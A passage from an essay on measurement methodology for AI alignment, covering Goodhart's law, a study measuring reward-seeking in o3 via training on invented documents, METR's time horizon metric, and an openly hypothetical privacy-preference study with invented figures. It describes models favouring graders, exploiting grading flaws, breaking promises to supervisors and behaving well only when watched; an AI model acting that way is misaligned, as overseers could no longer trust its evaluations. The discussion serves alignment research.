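Here A is the largest swing that a seismograph records at distance d from the epicentre, and A₀(d) is the swing that a standard shock would produce at that distance. A swing ten times as large adds 1 to the magnitude. Keiiti Aki later based a scale on an earthquake's moment, which is the area of the fault that slipped, times the distance it slipped, times the rigidity of the rock. Seismologists can measure moment consistently across regions and instruments. But it is a single number for the whole earthquake, so it doesn't help much in working out which places are most at risk. So in this century seismologists had to revive intensity scales based on people's reports.

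Ohnesorge concludes that scientists who want a true quantity will frequently have to stop measuring what the people concerned care about. One case is weak evidence that this happens frequently, and someone might build a scale of well-being that serves people and also passes the tests. Still, his dilemma is worse for alignment than for seismology. Seismologists could keep both scales and use them for different jobs. Alignment researchers are trying to measure what people care about, so a crude ranking of that would be better than a precise scale of something else.

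### When the thing measured responds

A cold thermometer cools bath water slightly, but a physicist can calculate by how much. People respond to measurement in less predictable ways. According to Goodhart's law, a measure tends to become less reliable once people use it as a target. If a government judges schools by exam results, teachers may spend their time on exam technique. Reward models are targets by design, because developers train language models to score highly on them.

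A model might even learn to pursue whatever it believes its grader rewards, which Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, call reward-seeking. They wanted to measure this tendency in o3, an OpenAI model. Telling a model in a prompt what its grader wants is an unreliable test, because models can be suspicious of such claims. The researchers instead changed the model's beliefs by training it further on invented news articles, papers and textbooks:

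1. They trained one copy of the model on documents in which graders reward a certain coding style, while another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite style.
2. They trained a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies the same tasks and compared how often each used the style.

If the first copy uses the style 70% of the time and the second 20%, the gap is 50 points in the grader's favour. The test must set the grader against another authority, because a model that learned only what the grader wants might assume that the user wants the same thing.

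Højmark and colleagues tested versions of o3 from successive stages of a training run that aimed at capability and included no safety training. The gap in the grader's favour grew over the run, while the gaps between other authorities stayed small. They found the same trend for honesty. In one test, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to finish its task. What the model believed the grader rewarded affected the late version's honesty far more than the early version's.

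The method also gave sensible results for models whose tendencies the researchers already knew. The gap was 86 points in a model that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to exploit flaws in its grading, compared with 33 in the original model.

Distinct properties can go together in everything researchers observe. For example, an aligned model and a reward-seeking one can behave identically while a grader is watching, so researchers may not be able to tell them apart by a good score on a test of values. The two may behave differently only when the grader is absent.

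The experiment is the best reply to this worry. Højmark and colleagues could not stop models from responding to graders, so they measured the response, much as Callendar calculated how far a real gas departs from an ideal one. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), suggests the technique could also measure other tendencies that are hard to test because models recognise evaluations.

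But Callendar's gas did not adapt to his correction. If developers trained models to show no gap on this test, a small gap would stop being good evidence. *Epistemological Vigilance for Alignment* (Shimi, 2022) compares the general problem to cancer treatment, where blocking some of a tumour's signalling pathways may lead it to adapt and rely on the others.

### Little time and perhaps no second try

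Melting ice behaved the same way throughout the roughly 250 years between the first thermoscopes and Joule and Thomson's absolute scale. AI developers replace their models every few months, so by the time researchers have checked a measure on one model, people may already be using its successor.

Shimi raises a more serious problem. The engineers of the Apollo programme got people to the Moon by testing everything, watching it break and fixing it. Researchers might not get a second attempt with an AI system powerful enough to cause a catastrophe. Epistemic iteration is dangerous if the first sign of a flaw in the current standard is a disaster. Waiting until such systems exist and then studying them directly has the same drawback.

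Researchers can reply that they mostly iterate on models too weak to do great harm. These models are also unusually convenient to study. Lewis points out that, unlike human participants, they don't get tired and an experimenter can reset them. If researchers mismeasure such a model, they usually only have to run another experiment.

The difficulty is carrying the measure over to stronger models. Gmelin could not tell from his thermometer that its mercury had frozen. Researchers might likewise not notice when a test of a model's values stops working because models recognise it as a test. Comparing old and new measures where both work teaches researchers little about models outside that range. It is therefore reasonable for Shimi to demand some guarantee of safety before anyone experiments with very powerful systems, even if researchers learn a lot from easy iteration on weaker ones.

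### METR's time horizon

AI researchers already use a quantity that they defined by a procedure without having a theory of it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon, which is the time that people typically take to complete the tasks that a model completes half the time. METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, runs the model on the same tasks and fits a curve:

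log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t),

where p is the model's chance of completing a task that takes people t minutes. The time horizon is the value of t at which p is 50%, which is 2^(α/β). If α is 6 and β is 1, it is 64 minutes, and the model will complete about 27% of tasks that take people 128 minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that these times apply to someone with little background on the project, such as a new employee.

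METR has corrected this instrument in stages, as thermometer makers did with theirs. In January, METR (2026) enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228, and removed or revised tasks with confusing descriptions, faulty scoring or easy opportunities to cheat. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added much longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

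Time horizons have grown exponentially, and this trend is much more certain than the individual estimates. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. One of the original paper's main authors wrote in a METR note (2026) that they had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data with different treatments of the human times. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%, but accounting for people's failed attempts raised the time horizons by 28% to 47%.

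Equal multiples of the time horizon are not equal steps in difficulty either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) uses the results of 26 AI models on METR's 228 tasks to estimate how difficulty for AI varies with the time a task takes people. Tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take them 2 minutes. Progress from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than progress from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both multiply the time horizon by ten. Early thermometers had a similar fault, since equal distances on the tube were not equal steps in temperature.

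Claude Opus 4.5 reached a time horizon of about 5 hours, and its successor, Opus 4.6, reached about 12. Lewis shows that if capability were proportional to the time horizon, the step between these two versions would be larger than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5. Using the logarithm avoids this odd result, but the data do not show that the logarithm is the right scale for capability.

It is also doubtful that there is a single property to measure. METR's note reports that time horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by sight. *The “Length” of “Horizons”* finds no sensible way to attribute the achievements of Isaac Newton or James Watt to the time horizon of their minds.

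The time horizon is still an encouraging example, because it lets people follow a trend they could previously only describe. But METR has two advantages that someone measuring values lacks. A program can usually check whether a model has completed a task, and human working time provides a unit from outside the test. Even so, METR warns in its note that developers can train models on anything a program can grade, so it is hard to design gradable tasks that do not overstate real-world performance.

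METR had to rely on human opinion when it added tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR's researchers scored new AI evaluations designed by models and considered none of them useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Judging what someone values is more like these tasks than like fixing a bug.

Measures of value also have less room for error. Newsroom America says that time horizons in METR's original plot double every four months. At that rate, an estimate that is wrong by a factor of two shifts a forecast by only four months. The important questions about a model's values are often about order, such as whether it will put honesty above its grader's approval when the two conflict. A small error could reverse the answer, and a reliable trend would not correct it.

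## A step-by-step programme for measuring preference

Nobody has an established method for measuring preference by successive correction. The programme below is a construction from the seven cases, and nobody has carried it out in full. It has eight stages:

1. Choose a narrow target.
2. Collect comparisons that people make confidently.
3. Among these, find anchors, which nearly everyone ranks alike under every wording.
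4. Build two or more instruments that work in different ways.
5. Vary the details of each one, as Regnault did with his thermometers.
6. Compare the instruments where more than one of them works.
7. Use the results to correct the earlier judgements.
8. Extend the measure to unfamiliar choices, and begin again.

Every stage uses the same example, which is measuring how much people value privacy against convenience. The example's numbers are all invented, but they appear beside figures from real privacy studies that had several of the same problems.

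### Choosing a target and anchors

"Privacy" is too broad to measure as a single preference. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026) describes an experiment in which people chose between hypothetical AI assistant subscriptions that differed in price and three features. The choices implied that users would pay $11.20 a month to keep human reviewers from reading their conversations, $6.46 to avoid sponsored answers and $2.97 to keep their conversations out of training data. A company could not learn from the average of these amounts how much users value each feature.

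The hypothetical researchers therefore ask a narrower question about a company's AI assistant, which saves users more time on subjects where they let employees read their conversations. They ask how many minutes of saved time a week a user would give up to keep employees from reading conversations on a given subject.

The researchers begin with judgements that people already make. Four hundred users compare pairs of topics, choose which one they would rather let an employee read about, and say how sure they are. The researchers keep the comparisons that people make confidently and answer the same way two weeks later. Nearly everyone, for example, would rather let an employee read about their travel plans than about problems in their marriage. These judgements provide a first standard for checking a new measure, just as people checked the first thermometers against what felt hot or cold to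 the touch.

A few comparisons are firm enough to serve as anchors. When two assistants save the same amount of time, 97% of participants prefer the one whose conversations nobody reads, in all six wordings the researchers try. *What Is Privacy Worth?* (Acquisti, John and Loewenstein, 2013) reports a real comparison of this kind from an experiment at a shopping mall near Pittsburgh. In one group, 95.7% of shoppers chose a $12 gift card that nobody could link to their name over a $10 card that identified them.

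Such an anchor fixes only an order, whereas melting ice gives a thermometer a number. It is still useful for detecting faults, because an instrument that gets the order wrong must be faulty. The unit in the example, minutes of saved time, also has limits. Ten minutes may matter more to a busy parent than to someone who has retired, so the results cannot show which of the two cares more about privacy. Twenty minutes may also be worth less than twice as much as ten.

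### Three instruments

The researchers give the same people three instruments on different days:

- **Pairwise choice.** Participants choose quickly between keeping a subject private and saving a certain number of minutes a week. The researchers vary the number until half the participants choose each option.
- **Price.** Participants name the monthly fee they would pay to keep employees from reading about the subject, and the fee they would pay to save ten minutes a week. Someone who answers $6 and $5 values privacy on that subject at 12 minutes.
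- **Choice after deliberation.** Participants read a page about who reads conversations and why, discuss it in small groups, sleep on it and choose the next day.

Like the quick choices, the deliberation ends in a choice between privacy and minutes, so agreement between these two methods is weaker evidence than agreement between the deliberation and the prices.

Next, the researchers vary each instrument's details. The results of real privacy measurements often change when such details do. In *How Much Is Data Privacy Worth?*, Winegar and Sunstein (2019) surveyed 2,416 Americans and found that the median person would pay $5 a month to keep data private but would demand $80 to give access. Acquisti and his co-authors found a similar effect with real gift cards. Everyone in the main part of their experiment could end up with either a $10 anonymous card or a $12 card that identified them. Of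 the shoppers who started with the anonymous card, 52.1% kept it, while only 9.7% of those who started with the other card swapped it for the anonymous one. Among shoppers who started with neither, 42.2% picked the anonymous card when its description came first and 26.7% when it came second, although this difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

The invented price instrument has the same fault. Across eight versions, the typical value for a single subject varies by 22 minutes, mostly because some versions use a fee to stop the reading and others use a payment to allow it. The researchers rewrite the question to describe two plans side by side, without calling either the current one, and randomise the order. The spread then falls to 5 minutes.

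They should still keep the old results. Shane Frederick, a marketing professor at Yale, suggested to Acquisti and his colleagues that sellers name high prices to signal that their dignity is not for sale. If he is right, part of the gap reflects something people value about privacy that the neutral wording leaves out.

### When the instruments disagree

Two instruments can appear to disagree just because one is noisier. Suppose 80% of people truly prefer a private assistant. If everyone reports their true preference 90% of the time when choosing but 60% of the time when naming prices, 74% will seem to prefer it based on their choices and 56% based on their prices.

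In *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026), O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues applied this idea to choices between gambles. They collected 323 earlier experiments and 424 newer ones. In roughly 70% to 80% of them, people seemed more cautious when choosing than when stating values, as Lichtenstein and Slovic had found. But after allowing for noise and differences between people, only 20% of the older experiments and 12% of the newer ones clearly conflicted with stable preferences.

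This test is too weak to justify dismissing most of the old evidence against stable preferences. The newer experiments also recorded which choices and valuations came from the same person. When O'Donoghue and colleagues used this information, and assumed that preferences and errors follow bell curves, they rejected stable preferences in about 80% of 84 groups of data. Anyone comparing instruments should therefore give all of them to the same people, preferably more than once.

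The first invented results, in minutes a week, are:

| Subject | Pairwise choice | Price | After deliberation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel plans | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Bank statements | 12 | 30 | 21 |
| Marriage problems | 21 | 24 | 22 |

The instruments roughly agree on travel plans and marriage problems but differ by up to 18 minutes on bank statements. Marriage problems rank above bank statements in participants' choices but below them in their prices. When the researchers repeat the study a week later, most participants give much the same answers as before on each instrument. Noise alone would not make one person put marriage problems first in nearly every choice and bank statements first in nearly every price.

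The group discussions offer a possible explanation. In groups where somebody mentioned credit ratings or insurance, the typical value for bank statements was 29 minutes, compared with 13 in the other groups. The researchers had not specified what might happen after an employee read a conversation. People naming a price were already thinking about money, so they may have had financial losses in mind, while people making quick choices may have thought mainly about a stranger reading their words.

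This explanation could be wrong, since people who already worry about their finances may be the ones who bring up insurance. The researchers test it by giving randomly chosen participants one of two new versions of the questions. In one, employees read the conversations, but a guarantee rules out any effect on credit, insurance or work. In the other, no person reads them, but a program passes relevant facts to lenders and insurers. Each cell below gives the values from choice, price and deliberation, in that order:

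| Subject | Someone reads it, without consequences | Nobody reads it, but there are consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Travel plans | 4, 4, 4 | 2, 2, 3 |
| Bank statements | 6, 7, 6 | 24, 23, 25 |
| Marriage problems | 20, 18, 21 | 4, 5, 4 |

The instruments now agree to within three minutes. The researchers had been measuring both dislike of exposure and fear of consequences under one name. There was no single answer to which subject is more private, because people dislike exposure more with marriage problems and fear consequences more with bank statements.

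### When splitting a concept is progress

Separating heat from temperature was useful because experimenters could change one without changing the other, as when ice melts, and because the two together explained things that neither explained alone.

Splitting preference into two parts should meet the same standard. Researchers should be able to vary each part separately, find that different kinds of instruments agree about it, and predict something new from having both parts. Otherwise, they could rescue any failed measure by declaring that each instrument measures its own kind of privacy.

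*Valuing Intrinsic and Instrumental Preferences for Privacy* (Lin, 2021) split privacy preferences in this way, separating a taste for privacy itself from the wish to avoid an economic loss. Participants answered a survey, then decided which answers to share with a smartwatch company in return for a chance to win a gift card. In one condition, each answer they shared raised their chance by one percentage point, whatever it contained. In the other, the chance also depended on whether their answers suggested they were a likely customer, meaning someone with a high income who planned to buy a digital device.

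Choices in the first condition show the taste for privacy itself, because participants had never heard of the company and the payment it offered did not depend on what they revealed. The difference between the two conditions shows the economic motive. Lin estimated the average taste for privacy at $0.14 to $2.37 per piece of information, with large differences between people.

The split also showed that a company would be wrong to assume that anyone who hid their income was poor. People with high incomes gained by revealing them in the second condition, but wealthier participants also tended to have a stronger taste for privacy. Lin found that for income this taste outweighed the economic motive, which a single measure of privacy would have missed. The result comes from a simple setting with one company and one use of the data, and people may understand the consequences less well when data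 change hands many times.

The invented researchers can test their split between exposure and consequences with a question that mentions both. If the two add up, bank statements should be worth about 30 minutes and marriage problems about 24. They might not add up, since people may especially dislike having their information read by the person who sets their insurance premium. The researchers then measure the two parts for health, a subject they have not used before, and get 15 and 18 minutes. They predict 33 minutes for both together, and the result is 31.

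### Correcting old judgements and extending the measure

At the start, most participants confidently ranked marriage problems as more private than bank statements. The new results suggest that this ranking is right about exposure but wrong about privacy overall. The researchers show participants their own answers, explain the difference between exposure and overall privacy, and ask whether they want to change the ranking.

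People might accept a correction just to be polite, or because the explanation sounds clever. Participants in Wu's experiment rarely noticed that their choices had been swapped, so agreement alone is weak evidence. The researchers therefore give some participants a sham correction, which is equally well written but has no support in the data. The real correction is accepted by 72% of those who see it, and the sham by 31%. Two weeks later, 68% still accept the real correction and 12% the sham. The difference between the two groups shows how much of the acceptance depends on the correction's content.

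The last stage applies the measure to something few people have a settled view about, such as an assistant that records everything said at home. The researchers approach it in steps, from a typed conversation to a recorded phone call, then a family dinner and a whole day. Asking about it directly would repeat Wedgwood's mistake of extrapolating far from two nearby points. Before asking about each new step, they use the answers from the previous one to predict what people will say. They also lend the device to volunteers for a month and record when they switch it off.

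The researchers' predictions are accurate for the phone call. For the dinner they are too low, but only among people who live with others. These participants may be thinking of relatives who never agreed to the recording, a concern that the researchers' definitions of exposure and consequences don't cover. The researchers can test this possible explanation in the next round.

### Signs of progress

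Five measurable signs would show that the programme was working. The invented study gives these results:

| Sign | At the start | After one round |
|---|---|---|
| Spread between versions of one instrument | 22 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Largest gap between unlike instruments | 18 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Typical error in predicting results the researchers did not use in fitting | 11 minutes | 4 minutes |
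| Range in which the measure works | Typed conversations | Typed conversations and phone calls |
| People who still accept a correction after two weeks | Not tested | 68%, against 12% for a sham |

Researchers could improve any one of these figures without measuring preference any better. They could remove the spread by using only one wording, or make two instruments agree by making them more alike. Prediction is the hardest to fake, provided that researchers record their predictions in advance. Before the second round of their water-quality study, Alexander and Kling recorded their predictions about income and region in a version-control system, which keeps a dated history of every file.

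Researchers may be able to establish the order of people's preferences before they can measure how strong those preferences are. *Unpacking privacy* (Skatova, McDonald and colleagues, 2023) used five methods to ask people how much they cared about protecting different types of personal data, and most participants ranked the types consistently across the methods. Skatova and colleagues cite an earlier study by Benndorf and Normann, which found that the money value of personal information differed between an auction and a take-it-or-leave-it offer. A researcher with results like these has a usable ordinal scale, but should not yet report differences in minutes or dollars as if they measured how much more people care about one type than another.

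### Signs of failure and what to do

The clearest sign of failure is a disagreement that remains after researchers have removed every cause they know of. For example, bank statements might still come out at 6 minutes by choice and 15 by price, even with the guarantee against consequences and whatever the wording, order or information. It would also be a bad sign if every round required a new split that predicted nothing, if people accepted sham corrections as readily as real ones, or if the instruments agreed only after researchers had excluded most participants.

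The researchers should first check their own analysis. O'Donoghue and colleagues point out that data that seem to reject stable preferences may only be rejecting an assumption about noise. The researchers should also be wary of a uniform correction, such as taking a third off every price. In the gambling data, choices tended to be more cautious than valuations when people compared a certain sum with a two-outcome gamble, but valuations tended to be more cautious when there were three outcomes.

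If the instruments still disagree, the researchers might report only the comparisons on which all the instruments agree, such as that travel plans matter less than marriage problems. If even the order depends on the instrument, they could follow Bridgman and treat the results as different quantities, each with its own use. A company could use prices to decide what to charge for a private plan, and choices after deliberation to decide which setting new users start with.

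People may also turn out to have no settled preference on some subjects. Measuring more precisely would then be wasted effort, and a company that trained its assistant on the results would be training it on answers that change with the wording of the questions. The company could instead let users decide for themselves and make the decision easy to reverse. Where one rule has to apply to everyone, a vote or a law would be a more honest basis than an average of such answers.

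Researchers need to set a stopping point in advance, because in an iterative programme they can excuse any failure as a step towards later success. They might agree, for example, to give up on a common scale if three rounds do not improve prediction.

### Proposals for a measurement theory of AI

Several published proposals cover parts of this programme, mostly for measuring AI systems. The most mathematical is Perrier's outline in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which combines the theory of scales, probability theory, and the practices of physical and psychological measurement. Perrier suggests that anyone who reports a measurement should declare four things: the objects and relations measured, the number system used, the rule that connects the two, and the changes to the numbers that would lose no information.

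For the privacy study, the researchers would have to state whether 20 minutes means twice as much as 10 or only more. That would improve on common practice, but declaring a scale does not show that people's answers fit it. Perrier also wants every property of an AI system to be a well-defined mathematical function of the system's state. Almost any scoring rule meets that condition, including a useless one. The proposal is most helpful once researchers have data to test the declared structure. Perrier accepts that some properties may have no single ranking.

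Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, draw on social science to distinguish four levels: the broad concept with all its meanings, an explicit definition, the instruments, and the resulting measurements. They complain that AI researchers often jump from the broad concept straight to the instruments. People who know nothing about the technology can still argue about whether an explicit definition captures what matters. In one of their examples, people with disabilities might object that a definition of demeaning text leaves out calling them "inspirational".

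The four levels also help to diagnose disagreements. If two instruments share a definition and give different results, at least one is faulty. If their definitions differ, the fault could lie in the definitions, the instruments or both. The privacy example shows a limit of this rule, because the researchers thought their instruments shared a definition until the results conflicted. Wallach and colleagues allow for revising a definition, but they emphasise practical reasons such as feasibility and cost. In the history of temperature, disagreements between instruments were a main reason for revising ideas.

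Alexander and Kling's framework fits preference best, because economists developed it for questions without a correct answer. It provides tests that answers can fail, such as the scope test, but gives less guidance on what to do when they fail. Alexander and Kling also leave one important check, whether a model acts as it says it would, to future work. A team could reasonably use all three proposals: Wallach's levels to define the target, Alexander and Kling's tests to check the answers, and Perrier's declaration to limit what the numbers are taken to mean.

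### Who could maintain shared standards

National laboratories maintain the temperature scale together, through the International Bureau of Weights and Measures. AI has nothing comparable, and *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) says that current methods of measuring AI risk generally lack standardisation, repeatability and precision.

The nearest equivalent is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, or NAAIMES, which brings together institutes from nine countries and the European Union. It used to be called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Britain became its coordinator when the name changed, according to the government press release *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

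The network's first guidance document, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), contains much that a programme for measuring preference would need. It recommends that evaluators define what they are measuring, measure its components separately, score all models in the same way, and record what they changed in each iteration and why. But it excludes tests of how a model is likely to behave, rather than what it can do, so it does not cover models' preferences. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the network's next priority is the capabilities of AI agents, not models' preferences.

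The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is another candidate. In August it published a draft framework to help organisations build their own AI evaluations instead of using generic tests, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). Custom tests suit a company with a particular product, but companies using different tests cannot compare results unless the tests have something in common.

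A shared standard for preference could start with that common part: a set of anchor comparisons, the exact wordings, and a panel of people who answer them every year. The standard could combine several instruments. Shimi (2022), in *Methodological Therapy*, points out that the International Temperature Scale joins many ranges by interpolation. Physicists can check the joins against absolute temperature, but for preference the only check would be whether the instruments agree where their ranges meet.

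No single organisation should control all of this. AI developers want their models to score well, and governments have an interest in what their citizens appear to value. The network or NIST could maintain the procedures while independent survey institutes in several countries collect the answers. They should publish their methods but keep some questions secret, as NAAIMES suggests for benchmarks, so that developers cannot train models on them. Whenever they revise the questions, they should give the old and new versions to the same people for a while, so that a change in the test is not mistaken for a change in what people value.
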